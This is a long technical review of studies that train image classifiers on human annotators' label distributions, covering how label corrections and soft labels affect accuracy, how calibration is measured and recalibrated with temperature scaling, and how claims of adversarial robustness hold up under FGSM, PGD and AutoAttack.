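The team then trained three small networks, six times each, on the original labels, the new majority labels and the soft labels. The simple network has one hidden layer, the deeper network has two, and LeNet is a small convolutional network. Comparing the results for original and majority labels shows the effect of the corrections. Moving from majority to soft labels keeps the most common class the same and changes only the rest of the distribution. For disputed images, those on which annotators didn't all agree, the table shows accuracy against the new majority labels and KL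 divergence from the new soft labels.

| Disputed images | Accuracy gain from corrections | Further gain from soft labels | KL, original labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | +1.7 | +0.9 | 1.92 | 1.54 | 1.03 |
| MNIST, deeper network | −0.4 | +4.9 | 2.05 | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, LeNet | −0.2 | +2.9 | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Ambiguous, simple network | +1.3 | +4.6 | 1.53 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
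| Ambiguous, deeper network | +0.7 | +6.3 | 1.53 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Ambiguous, LeNet | +4.4 | +4.4 | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

Soft labels improved accuracy in all six cases after accounting for the corrections. The smaller gains are uncertain. The MNIST test set has 457 images, about 40% of them disputed, so each disputed image changes accuracy on the disputed images by about half a point, and a gain of 0.9 points is fewer than two images. Pavlovic and colleagues found the MNIST gains on disputed images statistically significant only for the deeper network and LeNet.

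Correcting labels helped most where annotators agreed with each other but not with the original label. On the undisputed ambiguous digits, replacing the original labels with majority labels raised accuracy by 9.0 to 14.8 points, and soft labels added another 4.0 to 7.1. Without the majority-label control, the whole gain would have looked like a benefit of soft labels. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the original labels on the ambiguous digits were already soft, and switching to majority labels removed that softness as well as correcting the class.

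Corrected labels affect the test as well as the training. On disputed MNIST images, LeNet gained 2.7 points from training on soft labels instead of the original ones when it was scored against the new majority labels, but only 1.2 points when it was scored against the original labels. The deeper network gained 4.6 and 2.3 points, respectively. A study that trains and tests on new annotations can therefore report about twice the gain of one that tests on the original labels.

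The fit to the votes improved more clearly than accuracy did. For LeNet on disputed MNIST images, the KL divergence fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels. Switching from original to majority labels had also lowered it, by 0.55, without improving accuracy. The "not a digit" class may explain that earlier drop. The original MNIST labels don't include this class, so a network trained on them learns to give it almost no probability, which KL divergence penalizes heavily whenever annotators used it. On undisputed MNIST images, LeNet's KL divergence was about the same with majority labels (0.175) as with soft labels (0.181).

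Pavlovic and colleagues isolated the effect of correcting labels but not the effect of softening them. They trained no networks on smoothed majority labels, so any softening may have produced some of the "further gain from soft labels". They describe human soft labels as a regularizer, partly because networks trained on them varied less from run to run. They also saw this lower variation in a brief check on CIFAR-10S with four architectures, including a ResNet and a vision transformer.

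The classifier-made labels on the ambiguous digits provide a partial test of softness, because they are soft but contain no human judgments. On disputed images, networks trained on these labels scored 77% to 88% against them but only 54% to 56% against the human majority. LeNet's predictions were further from the human distributions after training on the classifier's soft labels (KL divergence 1.61) than after training on one-hot human labels (0.91).

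The networks' confidence is consistent with this. On the ambiguous digits, Pavlovic and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the deeper network's confidence in an image and the share of annotators who had been unsure about it. It was −0.72 with human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the classifier's labels. These figures come from the last epochs of training, so they may partly reflect that the network had fitted its targets. They are therefore weaker evidence of learning than the correlations on held-out CIFAR-10H images.

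The classifier's labels also gave a different digit from the annotators' labels on a third of the images, so the shape of the distributions isn't the only cause of the poor results. Pavlovic and colleagues limit this finding to the one method that produced the labels and say that better methods might produce labels closer to people's. They also warn against applying their results to natural photographs, medical images or language. Their networks were deliberately small, and digits don't have the clutter and hidden objects that make photographs hard to classify.

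### What shuffling the votes can show

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested directly whether information about individual images matters by giving each CIFAR-10H image some other image's votes. They shuffled the distributions once across all the training images, then trained the network on labels sampled from them. Accuracy fell to 12%, and they concluded that each image must keep its own distribution.

Shuffling the human distributions among images is a weak test of whether human uncertainty helps, because it destroys the class label along with the finer information about ambiguity. With ten classes of equal size, a shuffled distribution comes from an image of the right class only one time in ten. Shuffling ordinary one-hot labels would also reduce accuracy to about 10%. The network trained on shuffled distributions had a cross-entropy of 2.297, almost the same as the 2.303 of a network that gives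 every class 10% for every image.

Shuffling the label distributions among images within each class would be much more informative. One cat image might have 51 votes for cat, while another has 30 for cat and 21 for dog. If they swapped distributions, the most common label for both would still be cat. The training set would contain the same distributions, so its softness and average pattern of confusions wouldn't change. The shuffle would remove only the link between each image and its own ambiguity. Any drop in the network's performance would therefore measure how much information about individual images helps. Grouping the images by majority label rather than original label would keep the corrected labels in both the shuffled and unshuffled training sets.

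Neither Gheibi and Ghazizadeh nor Peterson and colleagues ran this test, but training on class-level labels comes close to it. Reshuffling the distributions within each class at every epoch would make each picture's average target the mean distribution of its class, which is its class-level label. Judging by the results of Peterson and colleagues, a network trained this way should fit held-out votes clearly worse than one trained on the real distributions, with a cross-entropy about 0.08 higher, but do almost as well on the one-hot labels of CIFAR-10.1.

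## Are the trained classifiers better calibrated?

Training on human label distributions makes a network less confident, and lower confidence alone could account for much of the gain in cross-entropy. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the network is also well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Measured calibration depends heavily on which labels count as right.

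### Right according to which labels?

The same predictions can have a high or low ECE depending on the labels used to score them. If annotators split 60 to 40 between cat and dog on each of 100 pictures, a network that matches them predicts 60% cat and 40% dog every time. The majority label is always "cat", so against majority labels the network has 100% accuracy at 60% confidence. Its ECE is 0.40, and it looks badly underconfident. If each label is instead one annotator's answer, drawn at random, about 60 of the 100 labels are "cat", so accuracy is about 60% and the ECE is close to zero.

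Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that ECE against the majority label is the wrong measure when people disagree. They hold that a classifier whose predictions equal the human distribution should count as perfectly calibrated. To test whether ECE meets this requirement, they scored an "oracle" that outputs the recorded vote shares on a language dataset with a lot of disagreement. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. On CIFAR-10H, where at most about 5% of votes differ from the majority label, such an oracle would have an ECE of up to 0.05.

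As with the choice of training target, the requirement makes more sense for predicting people's answers than for naming what was photographed. The majority label differs from the original on about 79 images. Even if all of them were among the roughly 1,200 images with strongly split votes, the majority label would still match the original on 93% of those 1,200. A network that is 60% confident on such images has the right confidence about what people will answer, but too little about the original label.

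### What ECE leaves out

Scoring against random human answers removes the artificial underconfidence, but it doesn't test whether a network distinguishes ambiguous images from clear ones. Suppose everyone labels half the images in a test set "cat", and the votes on each of the other images split 60 to 40 between "cat" and "dog". The table gives figures for three imaginary networks.

| Confidence in "cat" | ECE, majority labels | ECE, random human answers | Soft cross-entropy | Brier score against votes |
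|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on unanimous pictures, 60% on split ones | 0.20 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 80% on every picture | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 99% on every picture | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.15 |

The first network's predictions match the votes on every picture, while the second gives clear and doubtful cats the same 80% probability. The two still have the same ECE, whichever labels you use, because ECE compares averages within groups of predictions, and 80% is correct on average. Soft cross-entropy and the Brier score compare each prediction with the votes on that picture, so the first network scores better on both.

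*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a grouping of images. A network is calibrated if its prediction equals the average probability of each class within the group. A network that always predicts the base rates is calibrated if all images form a single group, but if every image is its own group, a calibrated network must predict the true probabilities for each image. ECE groups images by the network's confidence, which is usually far coarser than treating each image separately.

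Soft cross-entropy, KL divergence and the Brier score are strictly proper, which means that only the true distribution gives the best expected score.

Baan and colleagues propose a simpler distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and human shares. For the second network in the table, it is 0.20 on every picture. They call this a proper score too, but that holds only when each image has many votes. With a single vote, the distance is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the chosen class. On a picture that splits people 60 to 40, a network would do best on average by predicting the more popular class with 100% confidence.

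### Confidence after training on the votes

Peterson and colleagues compared average confidence on right and wrong answers, using held-out CIFAR-10H images, but didn't report expected calibration error. Networks trained on human distributions were much less confident in their wrong answers than networks trained on one-hot labels, and only slightly less confident in their right ones. This makes confidence a better guide to whether an answer is right. The two averages don't establish good calibration, because they don't show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

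Gheibi and Ghazizadeh measured calibration directly in their ten-run comparison of training targets on CIFAR-10H. Their version of ECE sorts predictions into groups of equal size, so no group has only a few images.

| Training target | ECE | Brier score against votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.070 | 0.194 |
| Label smoothing | 0.060 | 0.179 |
| Mixup | 0.098 | 0.150 |
| Human distributions | 0.019 | 0.155 |

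Training on human distributions reduced ECE by about three quarters compared with training on majority labels. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.004 to 0.006 for these two targets, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The way predictions are grouped doesn't explain the reduction either, because a smoothed version of ECE was also lower with human distributions (0.019) than with majority labels (0.082).

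Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, lowered ECE by only 0.01 at the strength tested. In Collins and colleagues' smaller experiment, however, uniform labels on the disputed images improved calibration as much as human votes did.

Mixup had the highest accuracy but the worst ECE. Its Brier score was 0.005 better than that of human distributions, which is within the variation between runs. ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. Because mixup networks learn from blended pictures, they may be underconfident on ordinary ones. If so, most of the calibration error would be easy to correct after training.

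A network that has learned almost nothing can also have a low ECE. The network that Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained on shuffled votes had an ECE of 0.029, less than half that of the majority-label network, because it gave every class a probability of about 10% and was right about 10% of the time.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh don't state whether they calculated ECE against majority labels or human answers. On CIFAR-10H, this choice can change a network's ECE by up to about 0.05, the average share of votes that differ from the majority. That is as large as the difference in the table between training on majority labels and training on human distributions.

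If the published figures use majority labels, switching to human answers would probably make the network trained on majority labels look even more overconfident. If they use human answers, switching to majority labels would make that network look better calibrated and might make the one trained on human distributions look underconfident. Soft cross-entropy and the Brier score both use the human votes, so this uncertainty doesn't affect them. They were 30% and 20% lower, respectively, for the network trained on human distributions than for the one trained on majority labels.

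### Recalibrating an ordinary network

Neither team reports recalibrating its networks before comparing them. Temperature scaling, a standard method that takes little compute, could have adjusted each trained network's confidence without changing its weights.

The method needs a set of labeled images that the network didn't train on. It divides all the network's logits for each image by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax step. It then searches for the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on the set, and the network uses that T for all future images. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

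For one picture, Model B from the earlier worked example predicted 98% cat, 1% dog and 1% deer, when the votes were 59%, 29% and 12%. At T = 2, its prediction becomes 83%, 8% and 8%. At T = 4.4, the best temperature for this picture, it becomes 59%, 21% and 21%, and the soft cross-entropy falls from 1.91 to 0.96, close to the minimum of 0.92. But dog and deer stay tied at every temperature, although more than twice as many people chose dog as deer.

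Temperature scaling applies the same temperature to every picture, and 4.4 would also be wrong for others. If model B produced the same logits for a picture that everyone called a cat, its original 98% would be much closer to the votes than 59%.

Temperature scaling can produce part of the pattern that Peterson and colleagues found. With two classes, a temperature of 2 lowers 99% confidence to about 91%, and 88% confidence to about 73%. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so using the same temperature for every image will often lower their confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones.

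### Fitting the temperature to human votes

Researchers usually fit the temperature, T, to majority labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* why this makes T too low for the classifier's probabilities to match the distribution of people's answers.

Suppose a network gives cat 90% and dog 10% on a group of pictures where annotators split 60 to 40 in favor of cat. The majority label is always cat, so the loss measured against it keeps falling as the temperature T shrinks and confidence approaches 100%. The loss measured against the votes is lowest at 60% confidence, which requires a T of about 5.4. A real set of images also includes clear pictures and mistakes, so the final T is a compromise, but with majority labels the ambiguous pictures lower T when they should raise it.

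Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H with two networks, a ResNet-50 with 97.3% accuracy and a vision transformer (ViT) with 98.1%. Both were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. They used 5,000 images to fit each recalibration method and the other 5,000 to test it. To compute ECE, they drew one human answer per image as the label, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results.

| Recalibration method and labels used | ResNet-50: ECE | ResNet-50: soft cross-entropy | ViT: ECE | ViT: soft cross-entropy |
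|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.692 | 0.050 | 0.678 |
| One temperature, majority labels | 0.043 | 0.363 | 0.045 | 0.346 |
| One temperature, smoothed majority labels | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.024 | 0.285 |
| One temperature, human votes | 0.015 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.278 |
| Matrix, majority labels | 0.045 | 0.395 | 0.047 | 0.394 |
| Matrix, human votes | 0.013 | 0.271 | 0.007 | 0.255 |
| Isotonic regression, human votes | 0.007 | 0.340 | 0.009 | 0.321 |

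The best temperature for the ResNet-50 was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with human votes; for the transformer, it was 2.04 and 3.07. The lower temperatures left an ECE of 0.043 to 0.045. This is about what one would expect, because a network calibrated to majority labels is overconfident about people's answers by roughly the share of votes that differ from the majority, which is at most about 5% on CIFAR-10H.

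The same results look different when measured by soft cross-entropy. Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses majority labels, achieves more than 80% of the reduction that comes from fitting a single temperature to votes. For the ResNet-50, cross-entropy falls from 0.692 to 0.363 with majority labels and to 0.293 with votes. Most of the excess loss came from extreme overconfidence, which can be detected with majority labels alone.

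The smoothed labels contain no information about how people disagreed. To make them, Tao and colleagues subtracted the network's average confidence in the majority class from 100% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the classes. On the ResNet-50, this worked almost as well as training on human votes, but on the transformer it gave more than twice the ECE. The amount of smoothing mattered a great deal. In a separate test on the ResNet-50, a fixed 10% gave an ECE of 0.074, worse than the 0.039 from ordinary temperature scaling. The network's average confidence happened to be a good guide to the average amount of human disagreement here, but it may not be elsewhere.

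The matrix method, Dirichlet calibration, replaces the single temperature with a learned 10-by-10 matrix and an adjustment for each class. It can learn, for example, that a high cat logit should also give dog some probability. It had the lowest soft cross-entropy for both networks when fitted to votes, but did worse than a single temperature when fitted to majority labels.

Isotonic regression fits a rising step curve from the network's confidence to the share of people who chose the network's top class. It had the lowest ECE on the ResNet-50, but also the highest soft cross-entropy of any method fitted to votes. Someone who chose a method by ECE alone would pick it over the matrix, which fits the whole distribution much better.

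Recalibration needs little data. On CIFAR-10H, the methods fitted to human votes reached an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.02 with about 250 images, and one vote per image was enough to fit the temperature.

Tao and colleagues found larger gaps on photographs of skin lesions. An EfficientNet on ISIC 2019 had an ECE of 0.187 when its temperature was fitted to majority labels and 0.098 when it was fitted to votes. But the votes came from simulated dermatologists whose chance of confusing two conditions depended only on the lesion's class, so the votes contain no information about which individual photographs are hard to diagnose.

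### Could recalibration replace training on the votes?

The recalibrated networks match people's votes about as well as networks trained on those votes. Fine-tuning on human distributions lowered the soft cross-entropy of Peterson and colleagues' eight networks from 0.46 to 0.82 before to 0.26 to 0.35 after. Fitting a single temperature to votes lowered it from 0.68 and 0.69 to 0.28 and 0.29 for Tao and colleagues' two networks. The comparison is rough, because Tao and colleagues' networks had also learned from ImageNet and the two teams tested on different splits of the images. Still, recalibrating the original networks with the same votes might have achieved a large part of the improvement from fine-tuning.

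The preprint *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measures how much worse a network does when its temperature is fitted to ordinary labels rather than human votes. Dogah trained three sizes of ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10, three times each. Dogah then fitted one temperature to ordinary labels on a validation set and another to the votes on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested both on the other half.

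The temperature fitted to votes was 1.26 to 1.32 times as high as the one fitted to ordinary labels, but it improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. For the ResNet-50, the score was 0.139 with ordinary labels and 0.136 with votes. The gaps between the two scores were the same size with isotonic regression. Dogah reports that the gap grows with the size of the network, but for images it rises only from 0.002 to 0.003, which is too little to establish a trend.

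These results agree with those of Tao and colleagues more closely than the headline figures suggest. On their ResNet-50, switching from majority labels to votes reduced ECE by about two thirds but lowered the Brier score only from 0.112 to 0.110. The Brier score squares each error, so small errors barely affect it. If a network's probability is four percentage points too high for cat and four too low for dog, the score rises by only 0.003.

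The ratio between the two temperatures was higher in Tao and colleagues' experiment, at 1.5 to 1.6. Their networks were much more accurate than Dogah's ResNet-50, which was 88.6% accurate. When a network makes few mistakes, its confidence needs little lowering to fit the ordinary labels, but people disagree about the images just as much. This may be why its temperature has to rise further to match the votes.

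Despite its title, Dogah's preprint does not test whether temperature scaling is enough. It compares against an "oracle" that is also a single temperature, but fitted to the votes. The gap therefore measures how much worse the result is when the temperature is fitted to the wrong labels. It doesn't show how much closer to the votes a network could get with a better method or by training on them.

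### What a single temperature can't change

The temperature sets a network's overall confidence, but the logits determine which images get uncertain predictions and which classes share the probability. With two classes, changing the temperature doesn't change how a network ranks images by uncertainty, because the image with the smaller gap between its two logits is always the more uncertain one. With ten classes the ranking can change somewhat, but the temperature adds no new information about the images.

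Training on distributions has a clearer advantage in calibration. It brought the network's uncertainty closer to people's in Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment, and Singh and colleagues report correlations with human entropy 61% stronger on average across their datasets. A network trained on the votes can also learn which second class people see in a particular picture. The matrix method recovers some of this after training, but it applies the same rule to every picture and can only use distinctions already present in the logits.

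In their language experiment, Baan and colleagues found that scaling with a single temperature lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but reduced the average distance from the human distribution only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of items with very large errors, but also the number with almost no error.

No known study compares training on CIFAR-10H's distributions with recalibrating an ordinary network on the same votes. Tao and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that change training. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes a similar comparison on other data, with 100 annotators per item and five runs of each method.

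| Method | ECE, majority labels | KL divergence from votes | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Hard labels, then temperature scaling | 0.038 | 0.212 | 0.491 |
| Human distributions | 0.098 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Training on human distributions gave a much better fit to the votes and a much higher correlation with human entropy, but a worse ECE against majority labels, as in the 60/40 example. The temperature for the hard-label network was about 1.05, so it hardly changed the predictions. A temperature chosen to match the votes might have lowered the KL divergence further. The study chose temperatures by KL divergence for its label-smoothing networks, and those networks still did worse than the ones trained on human distributions.

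## Do human label distributions protect against adversarial attack?

When someone deliberately tries to make a network fail, its loss is lower if it is less confident in its wrong answers, even if it gives just as many of them. Peterson and colleagues claimed that human labels make networks more robust to such adversarial attacks, but most of their evidence is lower loss. Accuracy improved for some of their networks under a weak attack, while a stronger attack defeated all the networks.

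### How the two attacks work

An adversarial attack adjusts an image's pixels to raise the loss that training lowered by adjusting the network's weights. Both attacks here assume that the attacker has a full copy of the network and can calculate the direction of that pixel adjustment exactly.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, for a total of 3,072 values. Under an l-infinity bound of 4, an attack may change each value by at most 4, which people can hardly see.

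The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses up the whole allowance in one step:

attacked image = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

Here x is the original image and ε is the bound. The attack raises or lowers a pixel's red value by 4, whichever would increase the loss.

Such small changes work because there are so many of them. Suppose a network gives cat 99% and dog 1%, which means the cat logit is 4.6 higher than the dog logit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attack moves each of the image's 3,072 values by 4/255, or 0.0157. If moving one value by a full unit would change the gap between the logits by 0.1 on average, all the moves together shrink it by 0.0157 × 0.1 × 3,072, or 4.8, which is enough to put dog ahead.

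That calculation assumes that the gradient stays the same along the whole step. In a real network it changes as the image changes, so a single large step can miss errors that are within reach. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recalculates the gradient after each one:

new change = clip(old change + α × sign(gradient at the current image))

The step size α is smaller than the bound, and "clip" returns any value that has moved past the bound to the bound. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write FGSM and PGD as one formula, with FGSM as the single-step case, and start from a small random change. When they use PGD in training, they take ten steps of size 2 within a bound of 8, so a pixel's value can reach the bound in a few steps and still change direction later.

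### One step against eight networks

Peterson and colleagues attacked the networks from their fine-tuning experiment, comparing those tuned on one-hot labels with those tuned on human distributions. They tried perturbation bounds from 4 to 8, found no significant differences among them, and reported only the results for 4. The table shows accuracy and cross-entropy against the original labels after the FGSM attack, sorted by gain in accuracy from largest to smallest.

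| Network | Accuracy, one-hot | Accuracy, human | Change in points | Cross-entropy, one-hot | Cross-entropy, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet preact | 17% | 29% | +12 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% | +11 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% | +8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% | +2 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| VGG | 7% | 8% | +1 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% | 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt | 25% | 24% | −1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
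| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% | −3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Cross-entropy fell for every network, by half on average. Accuracy rose for five networks, stayed the same for one and fell for two. Average accuracy went from 20.8% to 24.5%, and most of that gain came from ResNet, Wide ResNet and ResNet preact.

Gains of 8 to 12 points on 10,000 test images are too large to come from the choice of images. But Peterson and colleagues didn't report attacks on the networks they had tuned with mixup or class-level soft labels, so any softening of the labels could produce similar gains. They noted that earlier work had found mixup to improve adversarial robustness.

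### Were the attacked images also used for tuning?

The FGSM figures are averages over all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which Peterson and colleagues also used for tuning. They tuned ten copies of each network, each on a different set of 9,000 images, but don't report which images they used to attack each copy. If they used only the 1,000 images that copy hadn't seen, the test is fair, and the ten sets of 1,000 together cover all 10,000. If they used all 10,000, each copy had already been tuned on nine out of ten of the attacked images.

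Networks tuned on either kind of label would benefit from familiar images, so familiarity can't explain the whole difference between them. It could still distort the comparison, because up to 150 epochs of tuning on one-hot labels pushes a network toward putting all its probability on one class for each of those images, while tuning on votes teaches it to spread probability the way people's votes were split. The difference in loss might be smaller on new images.

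### Why the loss can halve without better protection

After training on human label distributions, PyramidNet's loss under attack fell from 5.7 to 2.8, although it made more mistakes. Lower confidence alone can reduce loss in this way, both under attack and on ordinary images.

Suppose a network never gives any class a probability below 0.01. Its loss on an image can't exceed −log 0.01, or 4.6, under any attack. If an attack made it give 91% to a wrong class on every image, its accuracy would be zero, but its average loss would still be lower than that of five of the eight networks tuned on one-hot labels. No attack can change the predictions of a network that gives every class 10% on every image, and its loss of 2.3 is lower than 14 of the 16 losses in the table.

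Judging roughly from the published averages, about nine tenths of the reduction in loss came from a lower loss per mistake, and the rest from fewer mistakes. This assumes that correct answers add nothing to the loss, in which case the loss per mistake averaged 7.1 for the one-hot networks and 3.7 for the human-label networks. If only the number of mistakes had changed, the average loss would have fallen from 5.65 to about 5.4 rather than to 2.8. Even for Wide ResNet, which had one of the largest gains in accuracy, the lower loss per mistake accounted for about two thirds of the reduction.

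Temperature scaling would produce the same pattern with no human labels in training. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and an attack on a picture of a cat has put the dog logit 6 above the cat logit. A temperature of 2 lowers the loss from 6.0 to 3.05, but the prediction is still "dog". The temperature also doesn't change the sign of any pixel's gradient in this two-class case, so FGSM produces the same attacked image at both temperatures. With ten classes, the attacked images could differ somewhat.

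A temperature of 2 is not extreme. Tao and colleagues needed a temperature of about 2 to recalibrate their networks to majority labels and about 3 to recalibrate them to human votes. Peterson and colleagues could have tested this explanation by recalibrating the one-hot networks and attacking them again.

### What happened under the stronger attack

PGD reduced accuracy to 0% for every network tuned on one-hot labels and 1% for every network tuned on human distributions. Peterson and colleagues expected something like this, because they hadn't trained the networks to withstand attacks. PGD used the same bound of 4 as FGSM, so nearly all the images that the networks still classified correctly after FGSM could be misclassified with a change within that bound, which FGSM's single step had failed to find.

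A network is robust on an image at a given bound if no change within that bound makes it give a wrong answer. One successful attack proves that the network isn't robust on that image, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because a different attack might succeed. The human-label networks were therefore robust on at most 1% of the 10,000 images, or about 100.

Peterson and colleagues emphasized that the loss rose more slowly with each PGD step for these networks and soon leveled off. They concluded that networks that behave more like people take much more effort to attack. But an attack succeeds when the network gives a wrong answer, regardless of how high the loss is. Measuring the effort would require accuracy after each step or the smallest change that causes an error on each image, and they reported neither. Less confident predictions would also put a lower ceiling on the loss.

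### When a weak attack makes a defense look strong

Misleading results of this kind are common in research on adversarial attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients, which gave attackers poor directions for changing an image even though harmful changes existed. Some used operations with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and others passed the image through so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

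Athalye and colleagues worked around each problem, for instance by replacing an operation that had no gradient with a similar one that did, or by averaging the gradient over a defense's randomness. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Four of the seven had been reported as robust on CIFAR-10, and the attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 9%.

They also listed five signs of obscured gradients:

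- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks fail on some images even when there is no limit on the change.
- Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger bound doesn't make attacks succeed more often.

The first sign is clearly absent from Peterson and colleagues' results, because PGD did far better than FGSM. PGD could still use the gradients, whatever softer labels do to them. The last sign is harder to judge, because Peterson and colleagues found no significant differences between bounds of 4 and 8 but may have meant that the comparison between the two kinds of label didn't change. They didn't report tests for the other three signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defense can pass all five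 checks and still owe its apparent strength to obscured gradients.

FGSM can mislead even when the gradients are usable, because it takes a single step based on the gradient at one point. Some researchers save computation by training networks on FGSM-style attacks alone. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several such methods on CIFAR-10 with a small network, PreactResNet-18. Under a strong set of attacks, networks trained with R-FGSM classified 43.2% of images correctly at a bound of 8 but none at a bound of 12. Networks trained with a related method, N-FGSM, still classified 30.3% correctly at 12. A network trained to resist one-step attacks may therefore have no resistance to stronger ones.

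### A second test with the one-step attack

Collins and colleagues ran the only other attack on networks trained with CIFAR-10H labels for which results are reported by label type. They used FGSM with the same bound of 4 on the networks from their 900-label experiment, and tested on held-out images. The table gives the loss on their two test sets after the attack, with 95% intervals.

| Labels on the 900 images | 3,000 images, CIFAR-10H labels | 100 images, CIFAR-10S labels |
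|---|---|---|
| Hard | 15.5 ± 7.5 | 15.8 ± 4.7 |
| Random | 13.5 ± 1.4 | 10.7 ± 4.1 |
| Uniform | 10.2 ± 3.8 | 11.8 ± 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10H | 8.8 ± 1.8 | 8.4 ± 1.6 |

CIFAR-10H labels gave the lowest loss of these four on both sets, but the intervals are wide. On the larger set, the interval for hard labels runs from about 8 to 23 and contains the average for CIFAR-10H labels. Uniform labels reduced the loss from hard labels by 78% as much as CIFAR-10H labels did, and the intervals for these two also overlap. So the experiment doesn't show that the content of the votes helps under attack.

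Collins and colleagues reported only the loss, not accuracy, so the networks may have made just as many mistakes whichever kind of label they were trained on. A loss of 8.8 corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 0.00015, and is much worse than the 2.3 of a network that gives every class 10%. These networks probably had higher losses than Peterson and colleagues' mainly because most of their training labels were still hard and they had much less training data.

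They also tried PGD, which had reduced accuracy to almost nothing in the 2019 experiment, but left it out because the results were unstable and needed further investigation.

### The standard test

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which is now the usual test. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correct only if the network withstands all of them. The first two are improved versions of PGD that set their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits. This ratio stays the same when all the logits shrink by the same factor, so lower confidence alone can't weaken the attack. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so obscuring them doesn't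 help against it.

AutoAttack's settings are the same for every network, so researchers can't accidentally choose ones that favor their own defense. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* says AutoAttack combines several attacks because some fail badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always works well. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

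AutoAttack is somewhat harder to withstand than a long run of PGD. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested ImageNet networks with both attacks at a bound of 4. The eleven least robust networks were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues put the difference at about one point.

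To settle whether human labels alone protect a network, researchers would need to measure its accuracy under AutoAttack on images it hadn't trained on. No known study has done this with CIFAR-10H labels, but accuracy would very likely be near zero. The networks tuned on human distributions had only 1% accuracy under plain PGD, and AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD.

Results for other networks without special training are similar. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy. In two of its training set-ups, robustness improved under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, though these differences were not statistically significant. The study used FGSM and PGD for its main results because accuracy under AutoAttack was too low to compare the networks. That is reasonable for ranking ordinary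 networks, but a network that ranks above others can still be vulnerable to attack.

### How robust can CIFAR-10 networks be?

The most successful defense is adversarial training, which attacks each training image using the current network and then trains the network on the attacked image. Athalye and colleagues found no obscured gradients in this method. The version they tested kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a bound of about 8.

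Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks based mainly on AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks in the ranking at a bound of 8, none published after 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' network ranks first, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it there. The table shows these results alongside those for human labels, but the bounds differ, and a bound of 8 is harder to withstand than a bound of 4.

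| CIFAR-10 network | Attack | Bound | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet tuned on human distributions | FGSM | 4 | 35% |
| Same network | PGD | 4 | 1% |
| Wide ResNet with ordinary training | AutoAttack | 8 | 0.00% |
| PreactResNet-18 trained with N-FGSM | AutoAttack | 8 | 44.4% |
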